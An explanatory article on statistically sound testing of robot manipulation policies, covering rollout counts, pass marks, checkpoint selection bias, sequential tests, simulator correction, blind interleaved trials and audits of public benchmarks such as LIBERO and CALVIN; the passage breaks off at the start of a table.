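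| True success rates | Rollouts per policy | Robot time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 | 53 minutes |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 2.3 hours |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 9.9 hours |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 | 41 hours |

Small numbers of trials are mainly useful for finding large faults. A few dozen rollouts were enough to show that trimming idle frames helped Cowling's Diffusion Policy, but 40 rollouts of each policy were too few to tell whether ACT, with 37 successes, was better than π0.5, with 30.

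Running more rollouts of one checkpoint can't show whether a training method is reliable. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy twice on the same 100 demonstrations with different random seeds. One model failed all 20 of its rollouts, while the other succeeded in 6 of 10. A developer who had trained only the first might have blamed the demonstrations for the failures.

### Choosing a pass mark

A test with several rollouts needs a rule for combining their results. If the rule requires all ten rollouts to succeed, a policy with a true success rate of 90% has only a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of passing. The table shows how often policies of different quality would pass under three rules.

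| Rule | True rate 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1% | 3% | 11% | 35% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 17% | 38% | 68% | 93% |
| At least 32 of 40 | 1% | 11% | 59% | 98% |

The second and third rules both set the pass mark at 80%, but the test with more runs is much better at rejecting weak policies. A pass mark such as the Siemens team's 70% is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

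The more tests a suite has, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in each of the 13 situations suggested earlier for the ball task, and has to pass at least eight of ten rollouts in every one. It would fail at least one test by chance 61% of the time. The developer would then look for a fault in how the policy handles, say, the lamp, even though it succeeds as often there as in the other situations.

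One way to reduce false alarms is to repeat any failed test with ten fresh rollouts and investigate only if it fails again. This cuts the chance of at least one false alarm in the suite from 61% to 6%. But a policy with a true success rate of 60% in some situation would then pass that test 31% of the time instead of 17%. The developer has to fix the number of repeats in advance, because almost any policy will eventually pass given enough attempts.

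### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 60%. The developer gives each one ten rollouts and picks the one with the highest score. On average, the chosen checkpoint will have succeeded in about 83% of its rollouts, because picking the highest score also selects for good luck. With 40 rollouts per checkpoint, that average would still be about 72%.

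Picking the checkpoint with the highest score can still be worthwhile when the checkpoints differ. If one of the ten truly succeeded 80% of the time and the others 60%, a developer who ran ten rollouts of each and broke ties at random would pick the best one about 45% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. However, the developer can't use the winning checkpoint's score as an estimate of its true success rate.

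The remedy is to run the chosen checkpoint again and report only the new results. In the example, 40 fresh rollouts would give an average of 60%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. If the developer then rejects that checkpoint and tries the runner-up, the runner-up needs fresh rollouts too.

The same bias affects choices between training methods. Cowling's first attempt to fine-tune π0.5 failed, so Cowling tried other settings on one set of 100 demonstrations. The best resulting model scored 9 out of 10, and Cowling adopted its settings for the main study. A model trained again with the same settings, demonstrations and seed scored 6 and then 8 out of 10. Chance could explain the drop, but a drop is also expected when settings are chosen for their high score. Cowling kept the pilot model out of the main results.

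### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

An ordinary statistical test produces more false alarms when developers look at the results to decide when to stop. For example, a developer who planned 100 rollouts per version might stop after 30 because one version is far ahead, or add 20 because the result is nearly conclusive. The 5% error rate applies only when the number of trials is fixed in advance and the results are tested once. Each extra check is another chance for random variation to produce a convincing gap. Five evenly spaced checks raise the rate to about 14%.

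A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP for trials scored only as success or failure. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and the largest number of trials they can run. Before testing starts, software calculates which combinations of success counts would justify stopping after one trial of each policy, after two, and so on. It spreads the permitted false alarms evenly over these stopping points. The developer then runs the two policies in pairs, checks the success counts after each pair and stops once they match one of those combinations.

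Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to two checkpoints from one towel-folding training run. Over 50 real rollouts each, the earlier checkpoint succeeded 56% of the time and the later one 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 rollouts of each. Raising the limit from 50 rollouts to 500 increased this only to 23, so a developer loses little by setting a generous limit.

Small differences still take many trials to detect. The researchers also tested a policy called Octo on putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects present more often in one condition than in the other. It succeeded in 59% and 68% of 100 rollouts, respectively, and STEP reached no decision. If those were the true rates, the developer would have to allow for about 500 trials in each condition. Success rates may still differ when a test is undecided, so a developer who treats them as equal could accept a version that has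 lost some ability.

Comparing many versions at once raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking at the results many times does. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to compare seven ways of choosing the random starting point from which a policy generates its actions. Seven versions make 21 pairs. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 66%. The researchers therefore ran STEP with the 5% divided by the number of pairs, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Most of the alternatives were no better than the usual random noise.

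#### Using partial scores

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1, such as partial credit for completed stages, with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, with score r₀ for the old version and r₁ for the new one, it updates

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

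The factor ξ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly each pair counts. The method chooses ξ using only earlier pairs, to make the evidence grow as fast as possible if the new version is better. Once X reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, the developer stops and concludes that the new version is better. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.

In the invented results below, the robot earns a quarter of a point each for starting, reaching the ball, carrying it and delivering it. To keep the sums simple, ξ stays at 0.5.

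| Pair | Old version | New version | Multiplier | X | X if only success counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.375 | 1.72 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.69 | 0.75 |

Each version succeeded twice, so the success counts give no reason to prefer the new one. The partial scores favour it because its failures came late in the task, but 1.69 is far below 20.

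If the new version is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so X does not tend to grow. X then behaves like the coins held by a gambler who starts with one coin and plays games that are fair at best. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, so X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it.

Snyder and colleagues replayed existing comparisons between a pretrained policy and one trained from scratch. The table shows how many of the 50 available rollouts per policy each method needed on the five real-robot tasks.

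| Task | Partial scores (N-SCORE) | Success or failure (STEP) |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 12 | 15 |
| Clear the counter | 16 | 23 |
| Cut an apple | 29 | Undecided |
| Clean up litter | 36 | Undecided |
| Fit a bicycle rotor | Undecided | Undecided |

N-SCORE used 286 of the 500 real rollouts and STEP used 376, counting undecided tasks at the full 50. On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE used 598 of 2,000 rollouts and STEP used 1,280. Most of this gain comes from the partial scores, since an older sequential method given the same scores needed only 260 real rollouts. However, N-SCORE was about 15% faster than that method on average over thousands of artificial comparisons.

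A version can have a higher average score but a lower success rate. One that always carries the ball but never releases it would average 0.75, which is higher than the 0.6 average of a version that delivers the ball in 60% of rollouts and never starts in the rest. A developer should therefore use partial scores to see whether a change gets the policy further through the task, and count full successes before accepting a version.

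Both methods assume that every trial comes from the same mix of situations. If a developer works through the placements from easy to hard and stops early, the result applies only to the easy ones. Drawing the placements at random avoids this.

### Blind and interleaved runs

Running more trials doesn't help if the two policies are tested under different conditions. Suppose two equally good policies each have a success rate 20 percentage points lower in the evening, when the light fades. A developer who tests one in the morning and the other in the evening will find a 20-point difference, and more rollouts would only make it look more certain. If the developer alternates between the two all day, both lose about 10 points and the comparison stays fair.

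Cowling tested the policy families in stages on different days. The median light level was 313 lux for ACT and 169 lux for π0.5, both below the roughly 500 lux in the demonstrations. Part of ACT's lead with 100 or 200 demonstrations could therefore come from the lighting. Within the ACT stage, Cowling shuffled the order of the tests, so comparisons between ACT models are more reliable.

Conditions other than light can also drift as objects and grippers wear, cameras get knocked, and operators become tired or more skilled at placing the ball. The T-shirt policy that failed after the laboratory was rearranged is an extreme case. Interleaving spreads such changes over all the policies, though it doesn't remove them. If the old version's results also fall halfway through the day, the developer knows to check the equipment.

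The operator should also not know which policy is running. Operators decide how carefully to replace the ball, when an attempt has clearly failed and how to score a doubtful case, and their expectations can influence each decision. Cowling recorded the demonstrations, ran the tests and knew which model was on the robot. A later check against the recordings changed 16 successes to failures and 6 failures to successes. These errors hardly affected the results because there were 1,340 rollouts, but the check was possible only because Cowling had recorded everything.

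Xu and colleagues combined these precautions in 1,250 real rollouts on five tasks that used two robot arms. For each starting arrangement, they ran all the policies in random order before moving on to the next, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. A small team can do something similar with a program that chooses the checkpoint and reveals its name only after the operator enters the score.

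### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Running more simulated rollouts can't correct a simulator's bias, but a few situations tested both in simulation and on the robot can reveal how large it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this idea in a method called SureSim:

estimated real rate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

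Suppose a policy succeeds in 78% of all simulated placements. The developer repeats 60 of those placements, chosen at random, on the real robot. In these 60, the policy succeeded 80% of the time in simulation but only 65% on the robot, a difference of 15 points. Subtracting that difference from 78% gives an estimated real success rate of 63% across all placements.

SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid even with few trials, however biased the simulator is. The interval is narrower than one from real trials alone only if the gap between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. If real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation across the paired trials must be above 0.5. A constant bias, such as simulated scores that are always 15 points too high, is therefore easy to correct, but a simulator that is right on average helps little if it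 is wrong about individual placements.

Experiments by Badithela and colleagues fit this pattern. They took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with about 120 other objects, building a simulated copy of each from a single photograph. For every real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions to reduce the effect of chance. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the interval was 14% narrower than with the real results alone, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulation no longer helped.

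With a saving of that size, 60 paired trials were as informative as about 75 to 80 real ones. The saving is small compared with the work of building a simulator, but a team that already tests in simulation gets it with little extra work. The correction applies only to the policy that produced the pairs, because the simulator may reproduce a new checkpoint's failures with different accuracy. SureSim is therefore better suited to a final check of one version than to testing every checkpoint.

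### Testing inside the training loop

Testing a policy only at the end of training may miss a better earlier checkpoint, and testing it only once midway may give a false impression of the training data. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study on robotic chess, researchers tested policies many times in simulation during training, and success did not rise steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

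Part of the reason was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. The researchers kept it constant in the main run, but when they branched off from a checkpoint and gradually lowered it, a step called a cool-down, the policy often improved. The best checkpoint from the main run had a success rate 18 percentage points lower than the run could reach with a cool-down. A developer who tests halfway through training should therefore cool down a copy first, or at least not take a poor result as proof that the demonstrations are the problem.

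Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *On Picking Good Policies*, tested policies after every round of training. Their policies solve planning puzzles, such as finding a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and don't control a robot arm. The policies learned from small puzzles that a conventional planner had solved, and the researchers tested them on 40 larger puzzles of each type. They ran each policy from each puzzle's usual start and, if it succeeded, from up to 50 other positions reached by random moves. They also looked for bugs, meaning positions where the policy failed although a solution existed, or took a longer route than necessary.

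The results were first used to choose among 240 saved policies. The table combines the ten types of puzzle, with 594 final puzzles that were not used to make that choice.

| How the researchers chose the policy | Final puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| The first to solve all training puzzles 20 times in a row, or else the last one | 45% |
| Lowest training loss | 48% |
| Most of the 40 larger puzzles solved from the usual start | 73% |
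| Best overall test score, including other positions and bugs | 73% |
| Best possible choice, made with knowledge of the final results | 78% |

Running the policies on larger puzzles greatly increased the number of puzzles solved. Testing the extra positions didn't increase that number further, but did favour policies with fewer bugs. On puzzles about moving passengers in a lift, the share of tested positions with a known bug fell from 67% to 48%.

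The second use was to steer training. After each round, the program continued from the saved policy with the best test score instead of from the latest one. This helped on some types of puzzle when training lasted only 40 rounds, but with 240 rounds it rarely helped and sometimes did harm. Eisenhut and colleagues point out that favouring a few policies can discard promising ones and produce policies that suit the test puzzles too closely.

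A robot developer who collects demonstrations for every failed placement faces the same risk, because those placements gradually become part of the training data. Some situations should therefore be kept out of both testing and data collection until the developer has to decide whether to accept a version. Testing on the puzzles was also easier than testing on a robot, because a given policy always makes the same moves from the same position, so one run per position is enough.

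### When real tests are scarce

In the REAL-I challenge, held at a robotics conference in 2026, teams trained policies for a two-armed humanoid robot on fixed sets of demonstrations, first for simulated tasks, then for real ones, and finally for the same real tasks at the conference. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had only a few real-robot evaluations a day, so comparing many checkpoints on the robot was impractical.

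The two leading teams chose checkpoints differently. NUS-CLEAR kept the shortest and longest 5% of the final demonstrations out of training and chose the checkpoint that best predicted the actions in them. RCL-Lab used the last checkpoint of each run. NUS-CLEAR scored 71.0 points out of 100 and RCL-Lab scored 69.1, but the teams also used different pretrained models and treated their data differently, so the scores don't show which way of choosing was better. NUS-CLEAR found that the prediction error helped it notice when a policy had begun to memorise the small final dataset, but did not reliably predict success on the robot.

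The simulated stage caught errors in data conversion and in the connection between policy and robot before they wasted real tests. It also showed that when NUS-CLEAR's policies performed tasks that needed only one arm, a small disturbance of the idle arm could disrupt the whole policy, and in some cases the robot collapsed. The team fixed this by removing the idle arm from the policy's inputs and outputs.

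Teams that did well in simulation did not always finish well. The two teams with the highest simulation scores finished fourth and fifth overall, while Deeptouch.ai scored only 7.3 of 20 points in simulation but came third in the final stage. The simulated tasks were different from the real ones, so these results are weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy. They show that a simulated test should resemble the real task before a developer uses it to rule out a policy.

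The move to the conference also affected the policies. NUS-CLEAR's earlier checkpoint did much worse there than versions trained further on about 100 local demonstrations, although the organisers had not deliberately changed the tasks. A version that passes in the laboratory therefore needs testing again where it will be used.

### A schedule for the ball task

These results favour running tests that don't need the robot more often than tests that do, and saving the most rollouts for versions that might be deployed. For the ball task, the schedule could be as follows.

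| When | What the developer runs | Time | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every checkpoint | Held-out action error, a check that the predicted actions would move the arm, and simulated tests if a simulator exists | A few minutes of computing, plus any simulation | Whether the run is broken |
| At two or three checkpoints per run | One rollout from each of the ten placements | Up to 8 minutes per checkpoint | Which failures to investigate |
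| Before accepting a version | Ten rollouts in each of the 13 situations | Up to 1 hour 50 minutes | Whether the version has a serious weakness |
| Before replacing the version in use | A blind, interleaved comparison with that version, using a sequential test | About 40 minutes for a large difference, many hours for a small one | Whether the new version is better |

Offline tests such as held-out error should rarely be enough to reject a policy that runs properly. Cowling compared pairs of Diffusion Policy models trained on the same full recordings, with one model in each pair using weights averaged over training. Held-out error differed by at most 1.5% within each pair. On the robot, the arm started in 12 of 20 rollouts with averaged weights and in 2 of 20 without them. With only two pairs, the averaging may not be the cause, but eight minutes of testing on the robot would have revealed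 a difference that held-out error did not show.

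## How testing during development compares with final benchmarks

The last step in the ball-task schedule compares two versions of one team's policy. To show other people how good its policy is, a team usually runs a public benchmark and publishes the score. The table compares this practice with testing during development.

| | Testing during development | End-point benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find faults in the task specification or the training data | To compare finished policies |
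| Timing | Many times, on successive checkpoints | Once, on the finished policy |
| Who chooses the situations | The developer, often in response to earlier failures | The benchmark's designers, before they know which policies will attempt it |
| What the team reports | Passes and failures in each situation, usually only to colleagues | An average success rate, usually in public |
| Decision that follows | What to change before the next version | Which policy to adopt, or whether a new method is an advance |

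A private test suite can't replace a benchmark. Cowling's ten ball placements show which of Cowling's policies did best, but a laboratory with a different arm, table and camera can't compare its results with Cowling's. A benchmark gives every group the same tasks, and a simulated one needs no robot. Benchmarks also provide some independent scrutiny, because someone other than the developer decided what the policy has to do and what counts as success.

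### An audit of five popular benchmarks

A benchmark score measures success on the benchmark's own tasks, but readers often take it as evidence of general skill at manipulation. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether five simulated benchmarks support that interpretation. The most popular of them, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026 alone.

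The researchers looked for four ways in which a benchmark score can be misleading. Ideally, they would have trained many policies on the same demonstrations and checked whether the benchmark ranked them in the same order as a representative set of real tasks. But there is no agreed set of such tasks, and retraining the policies would cost too much.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Diagnostic |
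|---|---|---|
| Shortcut solvability | A policy can score well without the ability that the score is supposed to show | Train a small, deliberately limited model and see how well it scores |
| Lack of statistical significance | A new record may beat the old one by chance | Work out whether the published averages are enough to prove a difference |
| Creeping overfitting | Policies have adapted to the narrow range of test scenes, or to the particular test cases | Draw new test situations that the training data still cover |
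| Data-source dependence | The score reflects how closely the training data resemble the test | Train a small policy on demonstrations recorded right beside the test situations |

#### A model that cannot read the instruction

To look for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues built a model with 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA. It had an image encoder but no language encoder, and no large-scale pretraining on robot data. LIBERO takes its instructions from a fixed public list, so the model received a learned code for each task instead of the words, which meant it could not follow instructions outside the list.

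| Benchmark | Small model | Best reported result without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, unfamiliar scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

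On three of the four LIBERO suites, the small model came within a percentage point of the best reported result. A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't prove that a policy understands language or has learned broadly useful skills, although a policy with those abilities would also score well. Similarly, Fei and colleagues had found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on some LIBERO tasks when the instruction was blank. Jiang and colleagues gave the small model a text encoder for SimplerEnv, where the instructions don't come from a short fixed list, but it still failed every time.

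The LIBERO figures are slightly inflated because the researchers tested several checkpoints on the benchmark and reported the best. LIBERO has no separate set of situations for choosing a checkpoint, so anyone who enters a policy can do the same. The small model's best checkpoints averaged 97.6%, while its last checkpoints averaged 95.1%.

#### Records that may be noise

Most papers publish only an average, which is often not enough to tell whether a gain is real. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 480 of 500 runs and a new one in 485, both from the same starting situations. If the new policy succeeded everywhere the old one did and in five more situations, the gain would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But the averages would be the same if the two policies had failed in entirely different situations. The new one would then have gained 20 successes and lost 15, which could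 easily be chance.

Jiang and colleagues calculated how large a gap must be to be significant regardless of the individual results. Only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv passed this test, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but readers would need the outcome of every run to check. The higher shares on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are partly due to fewer published results, which leave wider gaps between successive records. There is little room left for a gap on LIBERO, where six models averaged between 96.52% and 98.10% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026).

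#### Narrow tests

In CALVIN, the robot must complete a chain of up to five tasks on a table with blocks. The blocks start anywhere within a range in the training data but always in the same places in the test. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, all three policies they tested did worse.

| Policy | Tasks completed, usual positions | Tasks completed, new positions | Relative drop |
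|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

X-VLA, the newest and strongest policy, lost the most tasks, which Jiang and colleagues present as a sign that later policies suffer more. But the relative drops are so similar across the three policies that they are weak evidence of a worsening trend.

One SimplerEnv task is to stack a green block on a yellow one. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%, although stacked blocks appear in the training data. The single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policy may have learned to act as if every block sits on the table. Two weaker policies handled the raised blocks but did worse when the instruction reversed the colours.

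On LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues used the original program to generate new starting situations from the same narrow range, then ran each of three policies 10,000 times. Each policy's success rate differed by less than one percentage point from its rate on the original test cases. The policies had not memorised those particular cases, but the result doesn't show how they would do in a wider range of scenes.

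#### Training beside the test

SimplerEnv tests policies in simulated copies of real robot set-ups. Developers usually train for these tests on real recordings, so a high score suggests that a policy can handle the differences between real and simulated settings. However, the rules allow any training data, including data from the simulator, and a high score from a policy trained on that data doesn't show this ability.

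To show this, Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations in the simulator for each of four tasks, five around each test position, with the objects shifted by at most a few millimetres. They trained a separate policy of 22 million parameters for each task, and together the policies succeeded in 91 of 96 test runs. X-VLA, which is about 40 times larger and has broad pretraining, had a reported score of 92 of 96. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the scripted demonstrations until the policies scored well, so the experiment shows only that such a score is possible without general skill. They did not apply this diagnostic to the other four benchmarks, whose training data already cover the test or come close to it.

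#### Which benchmarks held up

RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa did best, although papers report results on them far less often than on LIBERO. They also underwent fewer tests, because the experiments with new test situations covered only LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. None of the four diagnostics examines whether a benchmark's success check fails to match its instruction, a mismatch that Song and colleagues found to be common in simulated tasks.

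Jiang and colleagues still recommend all five benchmarks for debugging and for comparing a policy with its earlier versions. Developers can use a benchmark to detect that a recent change broke something, even if the benchmark is poor evidence of general ability.

### A careful final evaluation

A final evaluation can avoid some of these weaknesses, which come from how teams run and report benchmarks. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute studied whether training a policy on many tasks first helps it learn a particular one. The team trained such policies, which it calls large behavior models, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including in-house recordings of more than 500 tasks. It then compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

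The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots and about 200 times in simulation, which came to 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The real trials were blind and interleaved. Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task, and other people rechecked about 27% of the recordings. The two groups disagreed on whether the policy had succeeded in 2.31% of the rechecked runs, and they gave different answers to about 6.25% of the individual questions.

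Overall, the pretrained models did better than the single-task policies after fine-tuning on the task in question, but had no consistent advantage without it. On 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned models' advantage was statistically significant on 3 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 when the team changed conditions such as lighting, textures and camera positions. On new simulated tasks, the fine-tuned models needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a policy trained from scratch. In a real-world breakfast-table task, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more of the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

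The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise, because effects of this size often can't be detected in smaller samples. The team's own statistics don't account for variation between training runs, which can be large, as Cowling showed by repeating runs with different random seeds.

The final evaluation also turned up faults. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, a fine-tuned model never left its starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts. After the evaluation, the team found a more general error in how robot data were scaled to a common range before training. The software had scaled some of the data with values from a different dataset. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team compared the original model with a corrected one in simulation. The corrected model did about as well as the original in normal conditions and better in changed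 ones. Both models' results are in *Data from: A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2026), a public dataset that lists individual outcomes for most of the study's comparisons.

The team had also debugged new policies during development on a simple simulated task, moving a box to the centre of a table, but still missed the scaling error. Other simulated tests were more useful, showing that idle frames at the start of some recordings made it hard for policies to start moving, as in Cowling's study. Cowling's repair, removing those frames, helped the single-task policies but made the pretrained model worse, because the model more often began a task that nobody had asked for. The team therefore kept the frames for pretraining and removed them only when it trained on individual simulated tasks.

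### The argument for testing during development

The argument that development tests find faults better than a final benchmark has four premises:

1. A test can expose a fault only in a situation where the fault affects the outcome, and developers can add such situations whenever they like.
2. A developer needs to know where a policy fails, and a benchmark average doesn't show this.
3. A fault costs less to repair when the developer finds it early.
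4. Knowing about a failure helps the developer to produce a better policy.

On CALVIN, tests with new block positions exposed a weakness that the fixed positions had hidden, which supports the premise about choosing situations. In *RoboSeed*, the checkpoint that completed nearly all the standard LIBERO runs also had a hidden weakness. It succeeded in 94.92% of runs with different lighting but only 60.77% of those with a different starting pose for the arm. However, those variants come from LIBERO-Plus, a public benchmark, so a developer can test a wide range of situations without having chosen them.

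Most published benchmark scores are averages, but benchmarks can also report progress by stage, as RoboEval (Wang and colleagues) does. This is a reason to report detailed results both in development testing and in final benchmarks.

The premise that problems can be fixed early depends most on when testing happens. The Toyota scaling error shows the harm of finding a problem late, because by then the team no longer had the resources to repeat its real trials. But this is only one case, and the project's early debugging task didn't catch the error.

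The last premise has the best experimental support. In the studies by Ankile and colleagues and in RoboLineage, demonstrations aimed at a policy's failures improved the policy more than the same number chosen without regard to them. A developer could use benchmark failures in the same way if the results identified them.

Together, the premises support early and detailed results more strongly than they support private tests. The most direct evidence that a testing method helps people find more faults is still the CheckList user study, which involved language models. A comparable experiment with robots would give two groups the same faulty policies and the same number of rollouts, and count how many faults each group found.

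### Objections and replies

#### Developers test what they already suspect

A developer who worries about lighting will test lighting, but may never think to test whether the arm can handle a raised block. The people who recorded the demonstrations are especially likely to overlook their own habits, such as always placing the basket on the right.

One response is to let outsiders choose the situations. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this with testers at seven universities, all with the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a server assigned two policies without revealing their names. The tester arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, ran both policies from closely matched starting positions, and recorded which did better and why.

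The server combined these preferences using an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model. In its basic form, each policy has an ability θ, and the probability that testers prefer policy A to policy B is

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

If policy A's ability is 1 higher than policy B's, the basic model predicts that testers will prefer A 73% of the time. This model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. Because testers chose their own tasks, Atreya and colleagues added terms for how hard a task is and how well it suits each policy.

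To check their ranking from 612 comparisons, Atreya and colleagues ran all seven policies on all the tested tasks, which took 4,284 episodes. Their ranking agreed better with this exhaustive one than rankings from conventional single-site tests did. This is good evidence that outside testers make rankings more accurate, but less direct evidence that they find more faults, because the researchers did not count faults. The testers' written explanations could help identify faults, and the researchers used a language model to turn them into a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses, with links to the recordings.

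#### Repeated use tunes the policy to the suite

A developer who keeps changing a policy until it passes the same tests may end up with one that passes few others. The experiment on SimplerEnv shows how closely a policy can be fitted to its tests, since five demonstrations around every test position were enough to produce a nearly perfect score.

Public benchmarks have the same problem, because anyone can look up their test situations and use them to choose a checkpoint, as Jiang and colleagues did with their small model.

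Developers can hold some test situations back until the final decision. The statistical case for this is sound, but none of the robot studies discussed here measured how much a team gains from it over a whole project.

Another response is to rotate the test situations. In the audit, new cases from LIBERO's usual range hardly changed the scores, whereas CALVIN's new block positions changed them a lot. A developer who replaces ten ball placements near the middle of the table with ten others there may learn very little. New situations should include positions, heights or backgrounds that the old ones left out. Rotation also makes it harder to compare a new version with last month's results. RoboArena avoids this problem by running both policies in each new scene, and a developer can do the same by keeping the old checkpoint and running it in the new situations too.

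#### Private suites cannot be compared

A company can report that its policy passes 95% of its internal tests, but outsiders cannot tell how hard those tests are. Publishing the test situations, the pass criteria and the outcome of each run would help. Another team could then at least check the statistics, as it can with the Toyota data, though it would need similar equipment to repeat the tests.

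Shared evaluations solve this problem better, but their rankings may not apply to the developer's own robot. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators to test policies in homes, offices, factories and other real settings. In one part, operators at 124 sites made 5,699 blind comparisons of policies that had not been trained on the task being tested. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned five VLAs on 20 tasks, five for each of four types of robot, using 100 demonstrations per task.

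The rankings after fine-tuning depended heavily on the robot. GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101, the arm Cowling used, while π0.5 came first on two others. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.24. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the order on one robot barely predicted the order on the others. The tasks also differed between robots, which may explain part of the disagreement. On the three robots in both parts of the study, the rankings before fine-tuning also did not predict the rankings afterwards well.

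A developer could use such a ranking to choose a few models to try, but would still have to fine-tune and test them on the target robot. Average success rates can also hide differences relevant to this choice. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks, but average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

### Benchmarks built to diagnose failures

Some recent benchmarks are designed to explain failures as well as count them. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind2Act World, which has 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten "Mind" tasks require the robot to remember something but involve only simple movements. Ten "Act" tasks come with exact instructions but require precision or good timing. Ten "Mind2Act" tasks combine these demands in a longer job, such as adding ingredients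 in a remembered order and turning down the heat at the right temperature.

Each task has three levels of difficulty, with and without changes in clutter, surfaces and lighting. The researchers tested six policies trained on the benchmark's demonstrations and three general AI models that controlled the arms through software tools, in a total of 56,700 episodes. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 52.7% of Mind episodes, 39.0% of Act episodes and 12.0% of Mind2Act episodes. The best of the trained policies had a 3.6% success rate on the combined tasks.

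#### Finding where an episode stops

A low score on the combined tasks might mean that the systems can't coordinate memory and movement. To check, Huang and colleagues identified the first error in each failed episode that the system could not recover from, and gave it one of 21 codes. The codes distinguish between, for example, misremembering an item, losing a grasp, and carrying on without checking that a step had worked.

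The diagnosis has three steps. Fixed rules first check the simulator's record of events and stages. If the rules can't identify the error, a language model analyzes the video and the robot's actions, but it cannot overrule them. People then decide the cases that the model marks as uncertain.

The researchers did this for GPT-6 Astra and two trained policies, G0.5 and InternW0. Most failed episodes ended before coordination mattered. In one task, the robot has to take a whiteboard off its stand, erase some added marks and redraw anything it erased by mistake. G0.5 did not lift the board in 299 of 300 episodes, so its success rate of zero doesn't show whether it could restore the drawing.

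Diagnosing failures can also correct a reasonable guess about their cause. In a task that requires the arm to deliver an object through a gate that opens and closes, most of the two trained policies' failures came after the arm had gone in, when it was too slow to withdraw or touched the closing gate. The obvious guess would have been poor timing on the way in.

#### What to record next

Huang and colleagues use the diagnoses to recommend new training data.

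| Finding | Recommended demonstrations |
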